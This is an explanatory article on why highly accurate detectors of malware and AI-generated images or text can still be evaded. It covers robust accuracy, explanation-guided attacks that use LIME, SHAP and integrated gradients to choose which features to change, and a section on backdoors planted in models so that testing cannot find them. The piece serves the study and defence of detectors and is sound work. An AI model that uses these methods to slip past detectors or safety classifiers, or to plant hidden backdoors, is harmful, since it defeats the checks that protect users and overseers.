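# What explanation-guided attacks show about a detector that its accuracy does not

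## What does a detector's accuracy measure, and what is an explanation-guided attack?

A detector is a program that flags an input or lets it pass. Different detectors flag malicious files, break-ins in network traffic, text written by a language model, or faked images. Many are classifiers, which apply a pattern that a training algorithm extracted from a large number of labelled examples, rather than rules written by a programmer. Developers test a classifier on examples kept out of its training and often report its accuracy, the share of all test inputs that it labels correctly.

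A detector can be highly accurate and still be easy to fool with inputs altered to evade it. In *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs*, Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta (2026) trained a malware detector that reads the sequence of functions a Windows program calls. It labelled about 95% of files correctly and wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. They then altered the call sequences of malicious files, choosing the calls that had raised the detector's score, and the detector labelled most of the altered sequences harmless. They changed only the extracted sequences and did not rebuild the programs, so the result does not show whether the malware would still run. The two findings are compatible because the accuracy was measured on unaltered files, while the attack tested sequences changed to evade the detector.

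### Scores, thresholds and counts

A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. MalConv, for example, is a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program and labels the file as malware if its score is 0.5 or more (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2019, *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*). The operator can usually change a detector's threshold. A lower threshold catches more malware but also raises more false alarms.

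Take an invented test set of 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless files:

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, here 920 out of 1,000, or 92%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless files that it wrongly flags, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags every file has a detection rate of 100%. Accuracy is the share of all files that the detector classifies correctly, here 920 plus 980 out of 2,000, or 95%.

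Because accuracy pools the rows, it depends on how many files each row holds. If *p* is the share of malicious files in the test set, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false positive rate, then

accuracy = *p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *F*).

Keep *D* at 92% and *F* at 2%, so that the detector behaves exactly as before, and vary only the mix:

| Malicious share of the test set | Accuracy | Accuracy if every malicious file got through |
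|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.6% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 95.0% | 49.0% |
| 10% | 97.4% | 88.2% |
| 1% | 97.9% | 97.0% |

In the bottom row, a detector that misses all malware loses less than one point of accuracy. A program that never flags anything would be more accurate, at 99%.

Test sets seldom have the same mix of malicious and benign files that a detector scans in use. Nearly two thirds of the files in the larger dataset of Wheeler and colleagues are malicious, whereas most files on a laptop are benign. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) uses the term spatial bias for training and test data whose distribution does not match real deployment, and lists it among the reasons published results for Android malware detectors are commonly inflated.

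A skewed mix of malicious and harmless inputs also changes the share of a detector's alarms that are correct. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate that receives one malicious input for every hundred harmless ones. For every 99 malicious inputs it flags, it also flags 100 harmless ones, so about half of its alarms are false even though its accuracy is 99%.

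An experiment in the same paper shows that accuracy can fall only slightly when a detector misses much more malware. Arp and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of Drebin, an Android malware detector, using 10,000 harmless apps from Google's app store and 1,000 malicious ones. When the malicious apps came from Chinese app markets, the classifier detected 96.4% of them. When they came from Google's store, like the harmless apps, it detected 84.6%. The share of malware it missed more than quadrupled, but accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The researchers also reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found unsuitable performance measures, at least in part, in more than half of them. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) repeats their list of pitfalls as current guidance, including neglect of the class mix.

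### Evasion and how to measure it

An evasion attack changes an input after the detector has been trained, so that an input it should flag passes as harmless. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or with the model during training. An evasion attack doesn't change the detector or its accuracy on the original test set, which contains none of the altered files.

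If an attacker could change an input without limit, evasion would be trivial, because anyone can swap a malicious file for a harmless one. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, a limit on how much the attack may change the input. For images, the budget is usually a distance. The attacker turns an image *x* into *x* + δ, and the size of δ must not exceed a limit ε. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) measures that size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. For a program or a paragraph, counting the changed features or words often makes more sense. NIST notes that altered text must also keep its meaning, and that altered traffic or program files must respect the rules of their format and use.

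The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs whose verdict flips to harmless, and it can't be interpreted without knowing which inputs are in the denominator. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues count only the inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. In the invented test set, with only malicious files under attack, those are the 920 malicious files that the detector had flagged. If an attack gets 690 of them past the detector, the attack success rate is 690 out of 920, or 75%. Dividing by all 1,000 malicious files would give 69%.

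Their paper also gives a formula that links the figures before and after an attack:

accuracy under attack = accuracy before the attack × (1 − attack success rate).

The formula assumes an attack on every correctly labelled input. Someone evading a malware detector has no reason to alter harmless files, so it is more useful to apply the formula only to malicious files, where accuracy is the detection rate. The result is 92% × (1 − 0.75) = 23%, which matches the 230 files that the detector still flags. If only 1% of all inputs were malicious, this drop in detection from 92% to 23% would lower overall accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points.

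Robust accuracy is a stricter measure. It is the share of inputs that the detector labels correctly under every possible change within the budget. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on image classifiers, explains that researchers rarely know it exactly because they would have to rule out every permitted change to every input. For common budgets, that is computationally out of reach even for very small neural networks. An attack tries only some of the changes. A success proves that an input is vulnerable, but a failure may only mean that the attack was weak, so the share of inputs still labeled correctly after an attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy. In the example, at most 23% of the malicious files are robust within that budget, and a better attack could lower that figure. Researchers with several attacks can tighten the limit by taking the best attack for each input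 instead of averaging over attacks, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends.

How strong an attack can be depends partly on what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, including its internal structure and training data. Wheeler and colleagues made this assumption. It is generous to the attacker, but NIST explains that it tests a system against the worst case. Arp and colleagues also recommend white-box tests where possible, citing Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design is public.

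In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the detector's output, which may be a score or only a verdict. Having only the verdict makes the attack harder, because the attacker cannot tell whether a failed change moved the score towards the threshold. NIST classifies intermediate cases as gray-box attacks. For example, an attacker may know which features a detector uses but not how it weights them. An attacker without access to the internals can also train a substitute detector and attack that one, hoping the altered inputs will get past the real one too.

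### Attributions, and the attack that uses them

An attribution is a number that indicates how far one feature of one input pushed the detector's score up or down. In a detector of AI-written text, the word "moreover" might have an attribution of +0.2 in a particular essay because it made the essay look more machine-written, while a spelling mistake that made it look less so might have −0.1. The same word could have a different attribution in another essay, since its effect may depend on the words around it. *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability* (Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues, 2020) similarly defines an explanation algorithm as one that takes a model and the features of one sample and returns one weight per feature.

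LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are three ways to compute attributions. LIME makes many copies of an input with some features blanked out, runs the detector on them, and fits a weighted sum of the features to the outputs. The weights are the attributions. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players, and assigns each feature its average effect on the score over all the orders in which the features could have been added. Integrated gradients starts from an empty input, moves in small steps to the real one, and adds up how sensitive the score is to each feature along the way. Integrated gradients needs access to the detector's internals to compute gradients, whereas LIME and SHAP can work from outputs alone. The choice of method affects which features an attack changes, but the idea of the attack is the same for all three.

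Analysts had uses for such numbers before anyone thought of attacking with them. A verdict alone gives a security team little help in deciding whether an alarm is real. Rosenberg and colleagues mention using explanations to find out why a model got a particular sample wrong and to show people the reasons for a decision. Arp and colleagues recommend that developers use explanation methods to check whether a detector has learned something about malicious activity or only a quirk of the dataset.

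An explanation-guided attack uses an explanation of why a detector flagged a file to choose what to change in it. The attacker computes attributions for one flagged input to find features that raised its score, changes those features within the budget, and submits the altered input to the detector. The attack succeeds if the detector now classifies the input as harmless. Otherwise, the attacker repeats the procedure on the altered input until the verdict changes or the budget runs out.

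Some variants compute the attributions only once. In all variants, the attributions determine where to make a change, but not what to put there or whether the program will still run afterwards. Rosenberg and colleagues deliberately separated choosing where to make a change from working out how to make it. In an image, one pixel is as easy to change as another, but a malware detector may read file headers, text strings and imported functions together, and some of these are far harder to alter safely than others.

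Rosenberg's team wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, their paper was the first to use explanation algorithms from the attacker's side, but Demetrio and colleagues had published a related attack in January 2019. Demetrio's team used integrated gradients to find which parts of a file MalConv relied on, then designed an attack that altered bytes in one of those parts. They used the attributions to choose the same region to attack in every file, whereas Rosenberg's team ranked the features separately for each file. Still, explanation-guided evasion of malware classifiers was an established idea by 2020.

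A year later, in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) examined how researchers score evasion attacks in general. The usual score is the percentage of all altered inputs that evade the detector. They objected that this percentage does not show whether the features the attacker changed were the ones that changed the detector's verdict, so it can give a false sense of the attack's success. They proposed computing attributions again for each input after the attack and comparing them with the changes the attacker made.

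## Why can an accurate detector be easy to evade?

Accuracy is an average over inputs that nobody picked with the detector in mind. Robust accuracy depends on the worst version of each input that an attacker could make within the budget. Write *f*(*x*) for the detector's verdict on an input *x*, *y* for the correct verdict, and *B*(*x*) for all the versions of *x* that the budget allows, including *x* itself. For inputs drawn from a fixed distribution,

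accuracy = the probability that *f*(*x*) = *y*

robust accuracy = the probability that *f*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ in *B*(*x*).

A detector that classifies every version in *B*(*x*) correctly also classifies *x* correctly, because *x* belongs to *B*(*x*). Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed accuracy.

However, high accuracy doesn't guarantee any minimum robust accuracy, because accuracy depends only on how the detector labels inputs drawn from the distribution. For example, a detector might label every file in circulation correctly but label one permitted variant of each malicious file as harmless. If nobody had written those variants yet, its accuracy would still be 100%, but an attacker who found them could get a variant of every malicious file past the detector. A larger test set wouldn't reveal the problem, since it would only contain more files from the same distribution.

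Real classifiers come close to this extreme. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but its robust accuracy is 0% when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. Attacks usually give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, but a limit of 0% is exact because accuracy cannot be lower.

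### Two detectors with the same accuracy

Two detectors can have the same accuracy but very different robust accuracy. In an invented example, detector A checks for a single feature, present in 98% of malware and 2% of harmless files, and flags any file that has it. Detector B checks for nine independent features, each present in 80% of malware and 20% of harmless files, and flags any file that has at least five.

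Detector A has a detection rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 2%. For detector B, the probability that a malicious file has exactly *k* of the nine features is the number of ways to choose *k* features out of nine, times 0.8 to the power *k*, times 0.2 to the power 9 − *k*:

| Features present | Calculation | Share of all malware | Removals needed to evade B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 126 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁴ | 0.0661 | 1 |
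| 6 | 84 × 0.8⁶ × 0.2³ | 0.1762 | 2 |
| 7 | 36 × 0.8⁷ × 0.2² | 0.3020 | 3 |
| 8 | 9 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2 | 0.3020 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 × 0.8⁹ | 0.1342 | 5 |

The unrounded shares add up to 0.9804, so B detects 98.0% of malware. Swapping 0.8 and 0.2 gives a probability of 0.0196 that a harmless file has five or more features. A and B therefore perform almost identically on unaltered files.

If an attacker removes one feature from each malicious file, detector A misses every file it had detected. Detector B misses only the detected files that had exactly five features, which were 6.7% of its detections (0.0661 / 0.9804), so its detection rate falls from 98.0% to 91.4%. On a test set that is half malicious, with the harmless files unchanged, accuracy under attack is 49.0% for A and 94.7% for B.

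B's robustness also depends on how many removals the attacker is allowed, so a claim that B is robust means little without that budget. With two removals, the attacker evades B on 24.7% of the inputs that B would otherwise detect. This rises to 55.5% with three removals, 86.3% with four, and 100% with five.

The example also assumes that the features are independent and that the attacker must change each one separately. If all nine came from the same piece of code, one edit might remove them together, and B would be as easy to evade as A. Counting the features in a detector's design therefore doesn't show how many changes an attacker needs.

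### Shortcut features

Detector A's feature is dangerous to rely on because it is easy to change. For example, if the feature is a trace left by a tool that most malware authors happened to use, they can remove it without affecting what the malware does. Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it predicts the label in a particular dataset but has little to do with what the label means.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) explains that training for accuracy under one fixed distribution favours every correlation that helps prediction, including shortcuts that break when conditions change. Two examples are consistent with this. The Android classifier that Arp and colleagues tested missed far more malware once the malicious and harmless apps came from the same store, and an intrusion detector relied heavily on one packet field. Such shortcuts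 can fail without an attacker, but an attacker can make them fail on every input.

As a remedy, *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts* proposes relying on features that cause the label, since these remain predictive when the environment changes. For malware, that would mean preferring signs of the harmful action itself. If a program has to encrypt a victim's files to do its job, its author can disguise the encryption but can't remove it. The paper also acknowledges that methods that discourage shortcuts often lower accuracy on the original distribution.

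### Distance to the boundary

A detector's decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score equals the threshold. Accuracy depends on which side of the boundary each input is on, and robust accuracy also depends on how far the input is from the boundary. In the invented example, every file that A detects is one removal from the boundary, while the files B detects are one to five removals away.

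An input with a high score can still be close to the decision boundary. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the shortest straight-line distance to the boundary is the gap between the score and the threshold, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Doubling all the weights and the threshold doubles the gap but leaves the distance unchanged.

More accurate models can even have smaller distances. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using attacks that pushed each image towards the class the network considered least likely. The researchers fitted this curve to the largest change that the attack had to make to any pixel value:

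distance = [4.3 × ln(1 − accuracy) + 8.5] × 10⁻².

On this curve, the distance shrinks by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. But the curve is only a summary of 18 models. It reaches zero at about 86% accuracy and can't be right beyond that, since a distance can't be negative.

### The number of input values

Small changes can add up when a detector reads many values. If the detector's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, an attacker can nudge every pixel slightly in whichever direction lowers the score. The total effect is the size of the nudge times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as one of 32 × 32 pixels, so with weights of the same typical size, the same nudge moves the score 49 times as far. Random noise would move the score only about seven times as far in the larger image as in the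 smaller one, because its effects mostly cancel.

This argument is incomplete because neural networks aren't weighted sums. Salvatore and colleagues point out that it doesn't easily explain why attacks that take many small steps, recalculating the direction each time, work better than attacks that take one large step.

Some mathematicians have tried to prove that high dimension makes evasion unavoidable for any classifier. Their proofs assume that each class is spread fairly evenly over the space of possible inputs, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real images violate that assumption. They estimated that the volume each class of images occupies shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises. With their estimates, one well-known lower bound on the probability of a successful attack falls below zero, so it gives no information about that probability.

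The same researchers then trained 192 networks on images at four resolutions. For the most robust network at each resolution, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed for attacks to succeed 90% of the time. For photographs of food, the change needed at 400 × 400 pixels was about 6 times smaller than at 64 × 64. It was more than 20 times smaller for identifying which AI generator had made an image, a task closer to fake-image detection. The researchers suggest that the effect may be stronger where a classifier relies on weaker cues.

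The measure is the average squared change per pixel value, and the larger images have 39 times as many values. Multiplying the average by the number of values shows that the total squared change grew, about sevenfold for food and by about 70% for the generators. The attacks therefore became harder to see even though the straight-line distance between the original and altered images increased. Whether high resolution makes a detector easier to evade depends on whether the budget limits the change per pixel or the total change.

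Salvatore and colleagues offer a different geometric explanation, which they call exponential misalignment. For each class, they consider all the inputs that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence. They sample these inputs by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network's confidence passes that threshold, then estimate the number of independent directions in which the samples vary. For the ten-class network, the estimate is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while natural photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20. Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, the network must confidently classify exponentially many images as cats, for example, when no person would see a cat in them.

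A set that extends in nearly every direction also comes close to nearly every point. In a simplified model, the set is an ellipsoid placed at random in a 3,072-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 networks and found that those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets. Even the most robust networks, at roughly 70% robust accuracy, had sets with about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images by the same measure.

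The evidence is a correlation between the measured dimension and how easily a network is fooled, and the two are not fully independent. A tiny adjustment to random noise is enough to make a fragile network confident, so the samples are still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction by construction. A high measured dimension may therefore partly be another measure of how easily the network is fooled. The tests also covered only image classifiers, and a detector that reads a program's function calls might behave differently.

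### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

If fragile features make a detector more accurate, giving them up should reduce its accuracy. Developers see this with adversarial training, a common defence in which they make the most damaging changes they can find to the training inputs, within a set limit, and train the model to label the results correctly. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that the method improved accuracy on unaltered images when training data were scarce but reduced it when data were plentiful. They also constructed a case in which no training method could avoid the loss.

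In their model, the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals *y* with probability *p*, say 95%, and −*y* otherwise. The remaining *d* features are weak. Each is a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at η if the label is +1 and at −η if it is −1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each weak feature alone predicts the label about 51% of the time. Their average is far more reliable because its standard deviation is only 0.01, which puts its centre three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time.

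An attacker who may shift every feature by 2η, here 0.06, can move that average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same shift is too small to turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but a classifier that uses that feature alone is only 95% accurate.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier escapes. If accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then robust accuracy is at most δ × *p* / (1 − *p*). The reasoning is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate. In 5% of inputs the strong feature points the wrong way, and the classifier can afford to get at most a fifth of those wrong, because its errors may total only 1% of all inputs. Now take one of the other 95% of inputs and shift its weak features to look like the opposite class. The result looks exactly like an ordinary input of the opposite class with a misleading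 strong feature. The classifier assigns at least four fifths of such inputs to that opposite class, so it is right about at most a fifth of the attacked ones, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. (Any errors it spends on other inputs only lower this limit.)

More data wouldn't help, because the conflict lies in the distribution. But the theorem requires that the strong feature is imperfect and that the attacker can shift all the weak features at once. The ranking reverses if the attacker can change only one feature, by at most 2. That attacker could turn the strong feature from +1 into −1 and defeat the classifier that relies on it, just as removing one feature defeats detector A. The same change to one of the 10,000 weak features would move their average by only 0.0002. Pooling many features protected detector B because each feature its attacker changed counted against the attacker's limit.

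Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that standard image datasets don't fit this model. They measured the distance between images of different classes and found that, with a handful of exceptions, it was more than twice the usual perturbation budget. If classes are that far apart, a classifier that labels every input with the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust within the budget. They concluded that the trade-off seen in practice comes from training methods, which fail to find classifiers whose scores change slowly around the data. Their proof shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples.

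Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues discuss a related result by Pal and colleagues, who showed that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a very small volume, and that one does exist if the classes are also well separated. The image datasets they examined met the concentration condition, but they considered separation practically impossible to check for real images.

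For some detectors, it is doubtful that the classes are separated. *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2025) argues that image generators can reproduce some real images so closely that nobody can tell afterwards which is which. AI-written text has the same problem, since a person could have written many of the same sentences. Where the classes overlap like this, perfect accuracy is impossible and the argument of Yang and colleagues doesn't apply.

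### Backdoors that testing can't find

A detector may also be easy to evade because the person who trained it wanted it to be. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how a dishonest trainer could add a secret way to flip the detector's verdict on any input by changing the input slightly. Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can verify. The altered model checks whether certain parts of the input contain a valid signature for the rest. If they do, it reverses its verdict. Otherwise, it gives the same verdict as the unaltered model.

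A tester who can only query the two models cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ, because that would require forging a signature. The models therefore have practically the same accuracy, and any other efficient test based on queries gives the same results for both. Such tests include attributions computed from outputs alone, as with LIME and SHAP, and attacks guided by them.

This guarantee assumes that secure signatures exist, that the tester has limited computing power, and that the tester can't look inside the model, where the signature check would be visible. A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read all the weights and the training data. The trainer tampers with the random numbers that the training method uses. This construction covers only particular training methods, such as random Fourier features, and assumes that a specific mathematical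 problem is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that a backdoored classifier can be indistinguishable from a robust one even though every input has an altered version that fools it. Both constructions rule out any general efficient test that would certify a detector from an untrusted supplier as robust, though neither suggests that ordinary detectors contain backdoors.

### Accurate image detectors under attack

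Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, measured the gap between accuracy and robustness in detectors of AI-generated images. They collected 4,800 real images, 19,200 images from four text-to-image models, and seven published detectors. Several detectors did badly on the new images even without an attack, so the researchers retrained four of them. After retraining, accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 63% to 99%.

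Accuracy depends on where the threshold is set, so Eddoubi and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) to evaluate the attacks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real image. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every real image scores higher than every fake one. On unaltered images, the seven detectors had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.99.

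In the white-box test, the researchers attacked each detector on 5,000 images, using its internal gradients rather than explanations to calculate which small pixel changes would mislead it most. With changes of up to 16/255 per colour value, AUROC fell to 0.00 for five detectors, including the two that had scored 0.99, and to 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two. The attack altered real images as well as fakes, which is why detectors could rank the real images as more likely to be fake than the fakes. Someone trying to pass off a fake would normally alter only the fake.

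Eddoubi and colleagues also tested transfer, meaning whether images altered to fool one detector fool another. Three of the detectors build on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Two others use convolutional networks, which look for local patterns, and share much of their design. The table gives the percentage by which AUROC fell, at the same budget:

| Images altered against | Tested on another CLIP-based detector | Tested on a detector from the convolutional pair |
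|---|---|---|
| A CLIP-based detector | 78–95% | 4–6% |
| One of the convolutional pair | 2–41% | 93–99% |

Eddoubi and colleagues found that an attack made against one detector worked well mainly on detectors from the same design family, so a detector's resistance to images made against a different design is weak evidence that it is robust. When they attacked six detectors at once and tested the seventh, its AUROC fell by 55% to 98%, whatever its family. They call this percentage drop the attack success rate, but it is not the share of images whose verdict flipped.

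The detector with the lowest accuracy on unaltered images resisted this combined attack best. Its AUROC fell to 0.36, while those of the two most accurate detectors fell to 0.13 and 0.26. Seven detectors are too few to establish that higher accuracy makes a detector easier to evade, but anyone who chose the most accurate of these seven would have missed the most resistant one.

A control experiment shows that the attack's effect depended on how the pixels were changed. Random noise with the same maximum change per pixel reduced AUROC by 10% to 16% on average, depending on the budget, while the combined attack reduced it by 65% to 87%. The altered images also caused losses of 20% to 81% in five recent detectors that other groups had trained independently.

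These are worst-case conditions. Eddoubi and colleagues do not claim that the changes are invisible, and they saved the images without lossy compression. Ordinary JPEG compression reduced the loss that the combined attack caused in the CLIP-based detectors from 87–98% to 45–67%, but mostly did not weaken the attack on the other detectors. They also warn that a detector that does well on the benchmark might still fail against an attack designed for it.

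Hashmi and colleagues found a similar drop with half the budget, on 1,000 real and 1,000 fake images. One detector's accuracy fell from 83.90% to 1.75%, and the number of fakes it caught fell from 736 to 24. The attack also succeeded on every fake that five other detectors had caught, but each of them had caught only 1 to 86 of the 1,000 fakes, and their accuracy before the attack was only 37% to 52%.

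## How does an explanation decide what the attack changes?

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients divide the same score by different rules, so they can rank the same features differently and lead an attack to change different ones. They also need different amounts of computation.

### Three formulas for an attribution

In the formulas below, *f*(*x*) is the detector's score for an input *x*, not its verdict, and *M* is the number of features.

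Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits its weighted sum to the detector's scores on randomly blanked copies of the input. For a copy *z*, write *z*ᵢ = 1 if feature *i* is still present and *z*ᵢ = 0 if it is blank. LIME looks for the weights *w*₀, *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on that minimise

Σ π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − (*w*₀ + Σ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ)]²

where the outer sum runs over the copies and the inner one over the features. The square brackets hold the gap between the detector's score and the weighted sum's prediction. The factor π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²) makes copies close to the original count for more, where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the factor falls with distance. The fitted weight *w*ᵢ is the attribution of feature *i*.

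LIME can even work from bare verdicts, coded as 1 and 0, although the explanation is uninformative if the detector flags every copy. LIME needs one query per copy. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain one prediction of a fairly simple classifier in under three seconds on a laptop, but one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. They designed LIME for human readers, so their version keeps only a fixed number of features and gives the rest a weight of zero, and an attacker who uses it gets a short ranking.

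The copies are random, so a second run can produce different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise because of the factor π(*z*). *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) instead treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. For an attack, the noise matters most when several features have similar weights, because a small shift can then change which one ranks first.

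The game-theory rule behind SHAP is the Shapley value. Let *v*(*S*) be the detector's score when only the features in the set *S* are known. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! × (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The second bracket is the marginal contribution, the amount by which the score rises when feature *i* joins the set. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With three features, the empty set has a weight of 1/3, each set of one other feature has 1/6, and the set of both other features has 1/3.

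Most detectors can't run on an input with missing features, so software has to fill the gaps. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define *v*(*S*) as the average score over inputs that share the known features *S*. In practice, programs often fill the gaps with values from other examples, as if the features were independent. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, warn that some of the resulting inputs may not resemble anything in the training data, which could distort the attributions.

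The exact formula requires a score for each of the 2ᴹ possible sets. The detector of Wheeler and colleagues reads 16 function calls from each program, which would give 65,536 sets. A text of 100 words has about 10³⁰ sets. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression yields exact Shapley values if it covers all the sets and uses a particular weighting that favours nearly empty and nearly full sets. Their method, Kernel SHAP, runs this regression on a sample of the sets.

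In integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, the empty input at which the calculation starts is the baseline *b*. For images, it might be a black picture. The attribution of feature *i* is

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα.

As α rises from 0 to 1, the point *b* + α(*x* − *b*) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The derivative measures how steeply the score responds to feature *i* at each point, and the integral averages it along the line. Multiplying this average by the feature's change from baseline to input gives its attribution. The attributions of all features add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), so the user can check the calculation.

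A program approximates the integral with an average over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and Wheeler and colleagues used 50. This takes far less computation than thousands of queries, but the attacker must be able to compute gradients.

A network first turns each word or function call into a list of numbers called an embedding, and integrated gradients works on those numbers. The usual baseline for text sets them all to zero, which corresponds to no actual word.

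### Why the top-ranked feature may not be the best target

Suppose a detector's score is *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃, every feature is 1, and removing a feature sets it to the baseline of 0. The score is then 2. The product *x*₁*x*₂ represents two features that matter only together, such as function calls that are harmless on their own.

Adding *x*₁ to a set of features raises the output by 1 if the set contains *x*₂ and by 0 otherwise. The sets that contain *x*₂ have weights of 1/6 and 1/3, so the Shapley value of *x*₁ is 0.5. By symmetry, *x*₂ also gets 0.5, while *x*₃ gets 1 because it always adds 1. Integrated gradients gives the same values. On the line from the baseline to the input, all three features equal α, so the slope with respect to *x*₁ is *x*₂ = α, which averages 0.5. The slope with respect to *x*₃ is always 1.

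| Features removed | Sum of their attributions | Actual fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.5 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| *x*₃ | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₁ and *x*₂ | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₁ and *x*₃ | 1.5 | 2 |
| *x*₂ and *x*₃ | 1.5 | 2 |

The attributions rank *x*₃ first, but removing *x*₁ lowers the score just as much. This is because the attributions divide the pair's contribution to the score between its members, while removing either member eliminates the whole contribution.

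A slightly different detector makes the ranking wrong. If the score is *x*₁*x*₂ + 0.8*x*₃ and the threshold is 0.9, the attributions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so an attack that may remove only one feature removes *x*₃. The score falls from 1.8 to 1.0, and the detector still flags the input. Removing *x*₁ would have lowered the score to 0.8 and evaded the detector.

The opposite problem arises when one feature can stand in for another. Let *f* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂), with both features at 1. Whichever feature is added first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Yet removing either feature alone leaves the score at 1. (Integrated gradients has no definite answer here, because the slope of the maximum is undefined where the two features are equal, as they are along the whole line.) The Shapley values are still useful to the attacker because they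 show that both features matter. A simpler method that removes one feature at a time and records the fall in the score would give both a zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between integrated gradients and Shapley values somewhat subjective, and give an example in which the two disagree. For *f* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each. Setting either feature to 0 lowers the score to 0, but an attack that changes only features with positive integrated gradients would never try *x*₂.

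If the score is a weighted sum of the features, each attribution equals the fall in the score from removing that feature, whatever else the attacker has removed. Removing the *k* features with the highest attributions is then the best possible attack with *k* removals. If features interact, the attacker may have to compare whole sets of features to find the best one, and a 100-word text has more than 75 million sets of five words. Ranking features by attribution avoids this search but is not guaranteed to find the best attack.

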